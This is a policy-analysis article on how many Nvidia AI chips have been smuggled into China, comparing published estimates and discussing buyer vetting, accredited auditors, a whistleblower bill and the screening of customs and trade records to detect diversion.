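In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of how many chips smugglers have brought into China. Its central figure is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power. A B200 counts as about two and a half H100s and an A100 as about a third of one, so the central figure comes to roughly 466,000 actual chips. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips are the second-largest entry in the estimate.

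The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggled chips would provide about a third of the computing power inside China at the central figure, a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end.

### Two ways of counting

One way to estimate smuggling is to count the chips that have allegedly left lawful channels outside China. Epoch AI collected 12 such cases from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 of the H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, so the other ten cases contribute about a tenth.

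The researchers then reduce this total, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. For Super Micro, they assume that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers got there. For Megaspeed, where nobody has proved diversion, they count anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips. They also assume that only about 80% of what the sources report is accurate. They then divide by an assumed detection rate of about 25% to account for undetected smuggling. The result is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

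The other count starts with sellers in China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers who each handle between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle of those ranges is about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Some companies arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI assumes that sellers handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the total to 146,000. The full calculation gives a higher number because a few very large sellers pull up the average.

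The estimate for 2025 uses a wider range of 20 to 200 sellers, since reporters published fewer counts that year. It also includes the possibility of much larger sellers between April and July, when the H20 was banned. One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in those months. The estimate for both years combined is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

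Estimates of the number of sellers come mostly from two newspaper investigations in 2024. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and contacted 25. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Neither paper interviewed most of the sellers it found, and some may have been middlemen offering each other's stock, in which case the same server could be counted more than once.

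Epoch AI calculates both counts by multiplying several uncertain numbers, so it uses a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the total and repeats this many times. Half of the results are above the median, and the 90% interval excludes the lowest and highest 5%.

The researchers then average the two counts in each simulation run, giving more weight to the first because indictments contain specific quantities. Weights of 60% and 40%, applied to independent draws from skewed (lognormal) distributions with these ranges, reproduce the published result almost exactly. Because independent errors partly cancel out, the combined interval is narrower than either original interval. If both counts were too high or too low together, the same weights would give about 600,000, with an interval of 200,000 to 1.9 million. Some shared error is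 likely, since five of the 12 cases are also evidence for the second count.

### The assumed detection rate

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI estimated the share partly from detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, which it considers closer to chip smuggling than the drug trade is. Its report gives two ranges for the share, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The choice between them barely affects its central estimate of how many chips were smuggled, but it does change the low end.

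The table shows the first count recomputed by hand. Taking the middle of the ranges for Super Micro and Megaspeed reduces the count from 282,000 H100-equivalents to 191,000, and applying the 80% accuracy assumption reduces that to 153,000. The last column excludes Megaspeed.

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Total without Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,090,000 |
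| 25% | 610,000 | 430,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 | 180,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 140,000 |

The choice of detection rate can change the answer by a factor of eight. Dropping one unproven case lowers it by almost 30%.

A single detection rate also probably does not fit every case. A buyer that orders $2.5 billion worth of servers from one company is probably easier to notice than one that orders 20 from a reseller, yet dividing the Super Micro figure by 25% assumes that smugglers moved another three times that amount undetected. If the detection rate is 80% for schemes as large as Super Micro and Megaspeed and 25% for the rest, the total is about 260,000, below the bottom of the published interval. If the rate for the smaller schemes is 10%, the total is about 400,000.

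A fixed detection rate of 25% also means that every newly discovered chip adds four to the estimated total, even though the discovery may partly reflect better detection. The EarthMade case, which became public after Epoch AI published its estimate, concerns sales in 2023 and 2024. If every chip cost what Lui paid in one transaction, the case involved about 8,500 chips. That would be less than 2% of the roughly 500,000 undetected H100-equivalents that the central estimate implies. Many more may still be discovered, since charges often come two years after the sales.

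Tax authorities can estimate undetected evasion by auditing taxpayers at random. Investigators could do something similar for chips, because each has a serial number. They could record the numbers of 200 smuggled chips in Chinese shops and data centres, then check how many came from known schemes. If 50 did, the detection rate would be about 25%. The sample would not be truly random, because dealers would choose which chips to show, but it would still be better evidence of how much chip smuggling is detected than a figure for tax evasion.

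### Other estimates

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers got about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their simulation covers two routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, which buy large numbers of chips directly from server builders or chip makers and send some of the chips on to China.

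They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They acknowledge that these data are probably unreliable. The Caijing investigation found 40 or 50 middlemen waiting for one owner of B300s, which suggests that a single machine could appear in dozens of listings.

After the Super Micro indictment of March 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

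| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk treated the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents. But CNAS had assumed about a third of the chips were A100s. Accounting for that lowers the figure to 103,000 H100-equivalents and the two-year total to about 415,000. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch assumes more of the chips were newer models.

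The estimates are fairly close, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they share so much evidence. ChinaTalk did not estimate 2024 separately. Epoch AI took its range for chips per seller and its number of sellers in 2024 from CNAS. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both used the Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times report of $1 billion in smuggled chips. If the 2024 press reports exaggerated how many chips a typical seller handled, all three estimates are probably too high.

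One new report can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro news.

A companion to ChinaTalk's article used different evidence to check the newsletter's total for lawful imports, domestic chips, smuggled chips and rentals abroad. It worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese AI models need and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which matches that total. However, smuggled chips make up only 16% of the total. Without them it would be 2.4 million, still well inside the newsletter's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the match does little to confirm the smuggling estimate.

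Trade records are more useful because they allow an estimate without an assumed detection rate. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Super Micro case's average of about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to roughly 100,000 chips, or more than a fifth of the estimated total, though some of the gap may have causes other than smuggling.

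Known cases are a poor guide to whether smuggling is rising or falling, because a crackdown can uncover more cases even as smuggling declines. A survey that counted sellers and their stock the same way every six months would show the trend better, even if it got the total wrong.

### The sceptical case

Smugglers can send servers by ordinary freight, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did, although Nvidia argued that its data-centre hardware was too large to hide or transport easily. In eight-chip servers, 466,000 chips would weigh about 7,600 tonnes, or 73 tonnes a week over two years, which is less than one large cargo aircraft can carry. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion.

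Huang has since dropped the claim. According to a congressman quoted in AFP's *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026), he admitted under oath on 1 December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. He said much the same in public two days later. He now says in his defence that Nvidia did not know (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told the company. Huang did not say how many chips were diverted, so his admission does not help to choose between the estimates.

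A better sceptical argument is that the estimates multiply a few mostly unproven allegations by a guess. Hao Global's plea agreement covers 1,776 chips that reached China, less than 1% of the known total. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the ten or more known schemes set a minimum for the volume of smuggling. Epoch AI more cautiously calls its count of allegations neither a minimum nor a maximum.

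If none of Megaspeed's chips and only half of Super Micro's servers went to China, the known total would fall from 282,000 to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That would still be enough for several large training clusters, and it excludes any undetected smuggling.

The evidence for earlier years is thinner. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a congressional committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when Chinese companies could still buy the H800 legally. ChinaTalk starts its count of smuggled chips in 2024 for a similar reason.

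### What first exposed the known cases

Prosecutors usually explain how a scheme worked but seldom say what first led them to investigate. BIS can learn of diversion from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, self-reporting by companies and end-use checks abroad, according to Tavenner. The table sorts cases by the earliest publicly known sign of trouble, which may not be the first one investigators had.

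| Earliest known sign | Cases | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Government monitoring | Megaspeed | The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024 |
| A seller's checks | Zheng, Kelly and English | Nvidia says the buyers failed its checks several times, but these may not have started the criminal case |
| Journalists | Five deals with about 9,000 chips in all, and the $1 billion trade of mid-2025 | Reporters interviewed sellers and obtained contracts |
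| Customs or seizure | Possibly Houston and Tampa | Agents stopped shipments in both cases, but may already have been watching the buyers |
| Unclear | Super Micro, ALX, EarthMade and Keelung, among others | BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public |

Tips and undercover work could lie behind several of these cases, since investigators protect informants and rarely reveal their methods before a trial.

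The five deals that journalists uncovered make up only about 3% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diverted chips. In one of them, a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance maker. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory site inspection by Nvidia staff. The list leaves out smuggling attempts known to have failed, so the order's inclusion suggests that the inspection didn't stop it. The public learned about the deal because the broker talked to a reporter, which suggests that an inspection can fail without the public hearing of it.

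Each way of finding smugglers is more likely to catch some schemes than others. Court cases overrepresent routes through the United States, reporters find dealers because dealers need customers, and a seller's compliance staff are more likely to stop a buyer with a poor cover story. All these methods could miss a Chinese company that buys through a foreign front and keeps the machines for its own use. Epoch AI assumes such private arrangements are a small part of the trade, partly because every known case involved a middleman. But cases with middlemen are the easiest to discover, so private arrangements could make up a larger share than the known cases suggest.

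For the same reason, the number of cases a check has exposed is a poor measure of how well it works. A check that exposed three schemes may have been applied to four schemes or four hundred. To compare the checks, investigators would also need to record each time a check failed to detect diverted chips, as they could for the William order.

### Paying for tips

A warehouse worker who repacks servers may know about a diversion before the goods leave for China, while the authorities can still seize them. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay such people to report it. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), someone whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. BIS would have to set up a secure reporting platform, open a formal investigation within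 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. The bill would also give informants confidentiality and protection from retaliation, and fines would pay for the programme.

A fine of $1.1 million for a B300 server, the example used earlier, would earn the informant $110,000 to $330,000 per server. In the Super Micro case, which involved $510 million worth of servers, a fine of twice their value would produce a reward of at least $100 million, more than most smugglers could pay their warehouse workers to keep quiet.

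However, the reward depends on what the government collects, so an informant who exposes a shell company may get almost nothing. The bill would most encourage tips about companies with money, including tips from their own staff. Someone in China or Southeast Asia might also doubt that American promises of confidentiality would protect them at home.

The model is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2.2 billion since 2011. These informants too receive 10% to 30% of the penalties, so Grunewald and Fist calculate that their tips helped the SEC collect between $7 billion and $22 billion. The SEC might have found some of these violations anyway, so the programme's effect is probably smaller. BIS also has far fewer potential defendants who can afford such penalties. Grunewald and Fist would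 go further and let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

The bill has support from both parties. A House committee approved one version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*), and the Senate passed its own version unanimously on 20 May. The last action listed for the Senate bill is "Held at the desk", meaning it had reached the House but not gone to a committee (wtfvote.us, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). In June, Representative Kean proposed adding the text to a larger House bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The bill does not seem to have been among the three export-control measures that lawmakers moved to put into the annual defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If it does not become law before this Congress ends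 in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

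## Vetting the buyer before the sale

A seller's main defence against diversion is the know-your-customer check, an inquiry into who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the chips. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the standing guidance for all exporters, begins by telling them to decide whether a transaction has any warning signs. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds 11 signs specific to AI chips and seven checks. Several of them cover American customers as well as foreign ones, so sellers should vet domestic buyers too.

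| Step | What the seller collects | BIS warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and registration | Business licence, date of incorporation, website | No advanced chips received before October 2022, or a sharp increase since then; a home address; little online presence, or suspicious differences between the English and foreign-language websites |
| Owners and ultimate parent | Shareholders, and the headquarters of the buyer, the end user and their parents | The buyer will not say where it or its parent has its headquarters |
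| Restricted-party lists | Names and addresses to compare with the lists | The buyer shares an address with a listed party, or has a similar one |
| Stated use | A signed end-user certification and the line of business | The recipient is a freight company, bank or mail centre with no need for many chips; a cloud company cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China |
| Delivery address and power | Installation address and a written statement from the data centre | The address is unknown, belongs to a law firm or virtual office, or is in a country that needs a licence; the site cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space |

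### From registration to power supply

BIS uses October 2022 as a dividing line because the controls, and the need for front buyers, began then. A later founding date is a weak sign by itself, since many honest AI cloud companies are that new and a smuggler can use an older company. Fortune Global, the Hong Kong logistics company that paid for part of the Houston order, dates from 2020, according to The Wire China.

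The seller next looks for the beneficial owners, the people who actually control the company, and for its ultimate parent. A buyer with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located. BIS had been asked whether this was still true, because it had moved the requirement into the Biden-era worldwide licensing plan and then announced that it would not enforce the plan. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that the requirement still applied, though genuine data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that BIS has not settled whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, which would matter for a joint venture that a Chinese and a Malaysian company own equally.

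Company registers show legal owners, who may be nominees holding shares for someone else. On paper, a person named Wang Lei owns all of Fortune Global. Reporters from The Wire China linked the company to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, because someone had set up Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address and one of its suppliers had called it a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. The share register alone would not have shown this. Lenovo had even less information, since its customer was Hao Global and it may never have heard of Fortune Global.

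Screening compares the buyer, its owners and its directors with government lists. These include BIS's Entity List and Military End-User List, its lists of people denied export privileges and buyers it could not verify, and the Treasury Department's sanctions lists. Software can do this quickly, but it finds only parties that officials have already identified. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, yet a search of the Entity List would not have found the company until late November 2026. A smuggler whose company is listed can register another with a different nominee. Comparing addresses as well as names, as BIS advises, can help identify the new company if the smuggler keeps the same office.

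Affiliates of a listed company can also pass vetting, because the restrictions do not automatically extend to them. BIS wrote a rule in 2025 to change this, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. For AI chips, the gap mainly concerns affiliates of listed companies outside China, since a Chinese parent already triggers the licence requirement.

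The seller then compares the buyer's stated use with its actual business and finds out where the servers will run. BIS recommends a written statement from the data centre that the end user is allowed to operate there and that the site can run the servers. This is harder to fake than a statement from the buyer, because a second company has to lie or be fooled. Ideally the seller also visits the data centre or sends an independent auditor.

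In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu ordered 2,400 chips from Lenovo and falsely named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. At 1.25 kilowatts each, the chips would have needed about 3 megawatts, not counting cooling. A call to the Thai data centre could have shown whether anyone had reserved that much power. Lenovo says Hsu falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances.

BIS suggests extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more, enough to power about 8,000 H100s, not counting cooling. But the remote-access rule of November 2026 applies from about 760 H100s, which need less than one megawatt. A seller who still uses the 10-megawatt figure from 2025 would not check data centres between those sizes carefully enough.

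### Sell, ask further or refuse

Honest buyers often show a warning sign or two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 new buyers are fronts for smugglers, and that 80% of fronts and 40% of honest buyers were founded recently. Checking founding dates would flag 16 fronts and 392 honest companies. The seller should ask all of them more questions, but it can't sensibly refuse them all. Suppose also that the data centre a buyer names has never heard of the buyer in 80% of purchases by fronts and 2% of purchases by honest companies. Checking with the data centre would flag 16 fronts and about 20 honest companies, and the seller should refuse any of these buyers that can't explain why.

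BIS forbids sellers from deliberately avoiding information about a sale, which it calls "self-blinding". Managers may think it safer to know less because a seller's liability depends on "knowledge". Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they will do with the goods. Such a company can be in a worse position than one that asked and got a false answer. BIS treats self-blinding as an aggravating factor in enforcement, as Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren stressed in a March letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

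Geraghty (2026) argues in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* that the law required Nvidia to know its buyers. Under BIS's narrower guidance, the duty to inquire begins with a warning sign, and Nvidia may see none when a distant reseller finds the customer. According to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026), US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in the company's due diligence.

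### A property company orders AI chips

Janford Realtor, the company in the Florida case, would probably have passed the first three steps. It was based in Tampa, the two men who owned and controlled it lived in the United States, and prosecutors do not allege that either was on a restricted-party list.

Comparing Janford's stated use with its actual business should have stopped the sale. A property company has no ordinary use for 400 A100s, and one that has never completed a deal has no obvious income to pay for them. A seller should have asked for the data centre's address and a contract with it, and refused the sale if Janford had neither.

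However, the US Department of Justice alleges that one of the four defendants, Brian Raymond, supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama. If the allegation is true, he would have learned nothing new by vetting his buyers. A check on Raymond by whoever sold him the chips would have been more useful, but an electronics company that orders Nvidia hardware looks normal.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that a sophisticated smuggler can set up or acquire a company whose business justifies a large order. Such a front passes the comparison that Janford failed. With a nominee owner it may also pass the ownership check, and it will not be on any list. If it rents real data-centre space, it passes the power check too, since that check shows only that the site could run the servers, which might still be moved later.

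Power is the hardest thing for a buyer to fake on a large scale, because a front company can easily rent space for 20 servers but probably not for thousands.

### What a licence adds

When a sale needs a licence, a government official reviews the buyer as well. The official earns nothing from the sale and can consult intelligence, export filings and applications from other sellers. If a company orders 500 servers from each of four suppliers, each supplier sees a fairly large customer, but BIS can see that the orders total 2,000 servers.

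A front company with American owners may avoid advance review, because buyers headquartered in the US are exempt from the November rule's five-country requirement. *For Compliance Teams* (Kenyon, 2026) relays a CBS News report that Nvidia sells its most advanced chips to ostensibly American-owned companies that Chinese entities control. With such a buyer, the seller's ownership check determines whether BIS reviews the sale in advance or reads about it in a monthly report.

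Reviewers can also approve the wrong buyer. *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026) reports a House Foreign Affairs Committee claim that Nvidia, with the Commerce Department's approval, sold at least 879,000 AI chips to companies linked to the Chinese military. Kenyon gives a similar number, nearly 900,000, but for Nvidia and AMD chips approved for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Some of those chips may never have shipped, because Chinese customs was holding up H200s. The approvals also followed a political decision to permit such sales, so they are weak evidence about whether officials can recognise a front company.

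*Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026), published by a minor outlet, alleges that a Chinese company got approval to buy H200s even though its Beijing office appeared vacant and its owners had links to a blacklisted fund. If this is accurate, an ordinary address and ownership check during the review should have raised both problems.

BIS has few people to check what applicants write. Grunewald writes in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that it has a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Four of the five countries in the November rule are in that region. Banks and Warren wanted the Commerce Department to verify end users in person before it reauthorised any licences, and argued that the department could no longer rely on executives with a financial stake.

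### Enhanced checks and accredited auditors

In a 2026 paper first published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Avellar and Grunewald propose three ways to strengthen vetting and rate how well each would work.

| Proposal | How it would work | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced know-your-customer checks | In high-risk cases, exporters or auditors search corporate records for hidden owners with specialised software, and the exporter files a form with BIS | Medium |
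| Audits of those checks | Accredited auditors or software platforms report on large customers, and BIS compares the reports with licences and shipping records to find missing ones | Medium |
| Line-of-business checks | An accredited auditor compares the declared use with registry filings and accounts | Low |

"Medium" means a check provides meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor can evade it. "Low" means a moderately resourced adversary can defeat it alone. Avellar and Grunewald say the ratings reflect their judgement, not empirical testing. The check that should have stopped Janford has the lowest rating, which makes sense if most serious smugglers prepare better than Janford did. BIS could test the ratings by having undercover buyers place orders with good and bad cover stories and counting how many sellers refuse.

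The audits would apply to customers that buy more than a set number of chips in 12 months. A limit on single transactions would be easier to avoid, because buyers could split their orders. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to divide their $55.6 million order into three, though perhaps for ordinary delivery reasons. A smuggler could still spread purchases over several sellers unless BIS combined the totals.

Grunewald's separate proposal, written with Onni Aarne, would require importers to hire a BIS-accredited export auditor to check that the chips stay with their authorised user. BIS could make hiring an auditor a condition of a licence, or waive the licence for buyers that hire one. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and new specialist firms could apply for accreditation. BIS would approve their audit plans and could penalise firms that did not follow them. Grunewald estimates, with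 high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 people to run the programme.

For every million chips, the proposal calls for about 70 site inspections a month, which would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year, which is 0.005% of the chips' purchase price, or about $3,000 an inspection. The 840 inspections a year would equal more than half of the roughly 1,500 end-use checks BIS now makes annually for all goods.

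Six months is long enough for a smuggler to deliver the chips and collect the money, so the inspections would mostly deter buyers who want to order again. The importer also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives lenient auditors an advantage. The Super Micro defendants allegedly had a "friendly" auditor. To keep auditors honest, BIS would probably have to reinspect some sites itself.

### Who pays, and who loses the sale

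The seller pays for a know-your-customer check, and the importer would pay for an export auditor. Neither cost is large. A $50,000 investigation of Hsu's $55.6 million order would have cost Lenovo less than 0.1% of the price.

Refusing an order costs far more. Lenovo would have given up about $5.6 million, assuming a profit margin of 10%. If the fine could be twice the order's value, accepting a doubtful order is profitable on average unless the chance of being fined is above about 5%. Asking questions can raise that chance, because the answers may later prove that the seller knew. The ban on self-blinding is meant to remove the advantage of not asking, but it works only if investigators can show that staff avoided the facts.

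Nvidia's recent behaviour suggests that outside pressure can lead a seller to vet its buyers more closely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* relays a Financial Times report that the company cut the list by more than half. It reportedly visited data centres, verified contracts and interviewed end users after Washington pressed it to tighten its compliance. The companies it dropped were not necessarily fronts, but Nvidia could have made these ordinary checks before it authorised the customers.

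*Nvidia clamps down on export rules* (Prickett, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since created a board committee to oversee export controls. The company is also hiring its first chief compliance officer, who will report to Jensen Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia's compliance changes came too late, interview guest says* (EconoTimes, 2026). Direct access to the board is useful because a chief executive is also responsible for sales.

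Better vetting by Nvidia does little if a server builder or distributor further down the chain is careless. Grunewald and Fist have proposed further-reaching voluntary measures, including contracts that forbid resale, regular audits of distributors' sales data and anonymous channels for employees to report smuggling (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). If only one supplier adopts them, it may lose business to less demanding rivals, whereas a BIS requirement would apply to all suppliers.

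Vetting can also delay honest buyers. A young cloud company in Malaysia with real customers may show several of BIS's warning signs and wait weeks for its servers, while a smuggler who has bought an older company passes the checks sooner.

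## Screening customs and shipping records

After a front buyer passes the seller's checks, the servers still have to be shipped, and every lawful shipment needs paperwork listing the shipper, recipient, description of the goods, weight and value. Analysts can compare these details with each other, with another country's records, and with the normal weight and price of an AI server. Discrepancies do not prove diversion, but they help inspectors decide which of many thousands of crates to open.

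### What records exist and who can see them

An exporter in the United States, or its freight forwarder, must file the details of a shipment electronically before the goods leave. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS, the Census Bureau and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can read these filings, but the government does not publish them. A server shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia produces no US export filing because it never passes through an American port. BIS learned of such shipments largely from companies and foreign governments until the November 2026 rule required a licence for them.

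| Record | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| US export filing | Parties, goods, quantity, value and destination | BIS, the Census Bureau and CBP |
| Air waybill (air freight) or bill of lading (sea and other transport) | Contents and parties | Shipper, carrier and recipient, and officials who request it |
| Warehouse receiving report | Goods and quantities that arrived | The warehouse and its customer |
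| Foreign customs declaration | Importer, supplier, tariff code, value and weight | That country's customs service and, for some countries, subscribers to commercial trade databases |
| National trade statistics | Monthly totals by tariff code and partner country | Anyone |
| Chinese procurement document | Buyer, supplier and sometimes the chip model | Anyone, while it stays online |

Commercial databases let outsiders follow individual shipments. *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the open-source investigation group All Eyes on Wagner, identified six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. C4ADS later found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

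These searches find only chips that are named in the declaration. At $31,000 a chip, $13.4 million buys about 430 chips, or roughly 0.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

Procurement documents show chips after they arrive. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) counts at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, often as part of large orders for many products. In one contract, a state research institute bought four A100s for a "communications management platform". Investigators can start with the supplier named in such a document and work backwards.

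### Why no tariff code isolates controlled chips

Customs services sort goods by tariff codes, which *Customs tariff classification and the use of assistive technologies* compares to "buckets" for goods with similar characteristics. More than 200 countries base their codes on the same international system. The first six digits mean the same thing in all of these countries, and each country can add its own digits for finer categories.

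Complete AI servers usually fall under tariff code 8471.50, which covers the processing units of computers. CBP (2026) classified a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, under that code in March. Accelerator boards sold separately typically fall under 8473.30, which covers computer parts and accessories. AI servers therefore share a code with much cheaper machines, and accelerator boards with many ordinary components. TrendForce (2025) notes that Taiwan's trade administration publishes only the first four digits, which groups Nvidia's servers with budget laptops.

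Export controls depend on a chip's performance, which tariff codes normally don't record. A recent US import tariff is a partial exception. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes provisions that define chips by total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. One covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls within both ranges, but the H100's memory is too slow and the B200's TPP is too high.

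Customs services can thus write a performance test into a tariff code. But this one applies to goods entering the United States, so it doesn't help identify a server on its way from Malaysia to China. Malaysia could add a similar category for exports, which would at least force a smuggler to make a specific false statement.

### Comparing both countries' records

Every export from one country should appear as an import somewhere else. A partner-country comparison looks for goods that only one side recorded:

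1. Choose a tariff code and a period. Add up what the first country recorded as exports to the second, and what the second recorded as imports from the first.
2. Add freight and insurance to the export figure, because import values usually include these costs and export values do not.
3. Allow for goods that left in one period and arrived in the next.
4. Check for trade through a third place, such as Hong Kong, since the two countries may then name different partners.
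5. Compare weights as well as values. If only the values differ, someone may have misstated the price. If the weights differ too, one side probably recorded the goods under another code or partner, or not at all.

If M is the recorded imports, X the recorded exports and f the cost of freight and insurance as a share of the goods' value, then:

Gap = M − X × (1 + f)

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records of their server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Adding 5% to Malaysia's figure for shipping costs leaves a gap of $3.17 billion. Adding 20% still leaves $3.08 billion, so shipping costs cannot explain the gap.

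The gap is also unusually large, with China's figure for servers from Malaysia more than six times Malaysia's. By comparison, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* puts the cumulative difference between partners' records of China's trade from 2018 to 2024 at 1.3%, although this total can hide larger gaps that cancel out.

Smuggling would produce this pattern, because a smuggler has a reason to disguise a server when it leaves Malaysia but much less reason to lie to Chinese customs, which does not enforce American export law. The import total alone would prove little, since Chinese companies could lawfully buy servers with H20s until April 2025. But an exporter of lawful servers would have no obvious reason to keep them out of Malaysia's records.

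A gap between Chinese import records and Malaysian export records can also have innocent explanations. China generally attributes imports to the country where the goods were made. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a Singaporean trader, who sells it to a customer in Shanghai, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Malaysia may also leave out goods that only pass through a free-trade zone, where traders can store and forward goods without formally importing them. Transit would explain the gap, but a controlled server bound for China still needs an American licence.

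An analyst could test these explanations by comparing the two countries' records of ordinary laptops shipped on the same route. If China's figure for laptops is also six times Malaysia's, differing recording rules are the likely cause. If the laptop figures roughly agree, smuggling becomes more plausible. Monthly figures would also help, because smuggled B200 servers reached the Chinese black market in large numbers in mid-May 2025.

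### Comparing imports with data-centre capacity

Chips that stay in a country need buildings and electricity, so an analyst can compare a country's chip imports with its data-centre capacity. The analyst subtracts recorded re-exports from the value of imports, divides the remainder by the price of a chip and multiplies by the power each chip draws. The result is the capacity the country should have added if the remaining chips stayed there.

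According to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*, Taiwan exported $3.6 billion worth of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reports another $2.74 billion for April, based on a social media post that cited Taiwanese data. At $34,000 a chip, the average for Megaspeed's imports, the four-month total of $6.3 billion corresponds to about 186,000 chips. At 1.25 kilowatts each, they would need some 230 megawatts before cooling, which is large compared with the few hundred megawatts that all of Thailand's data centres have.

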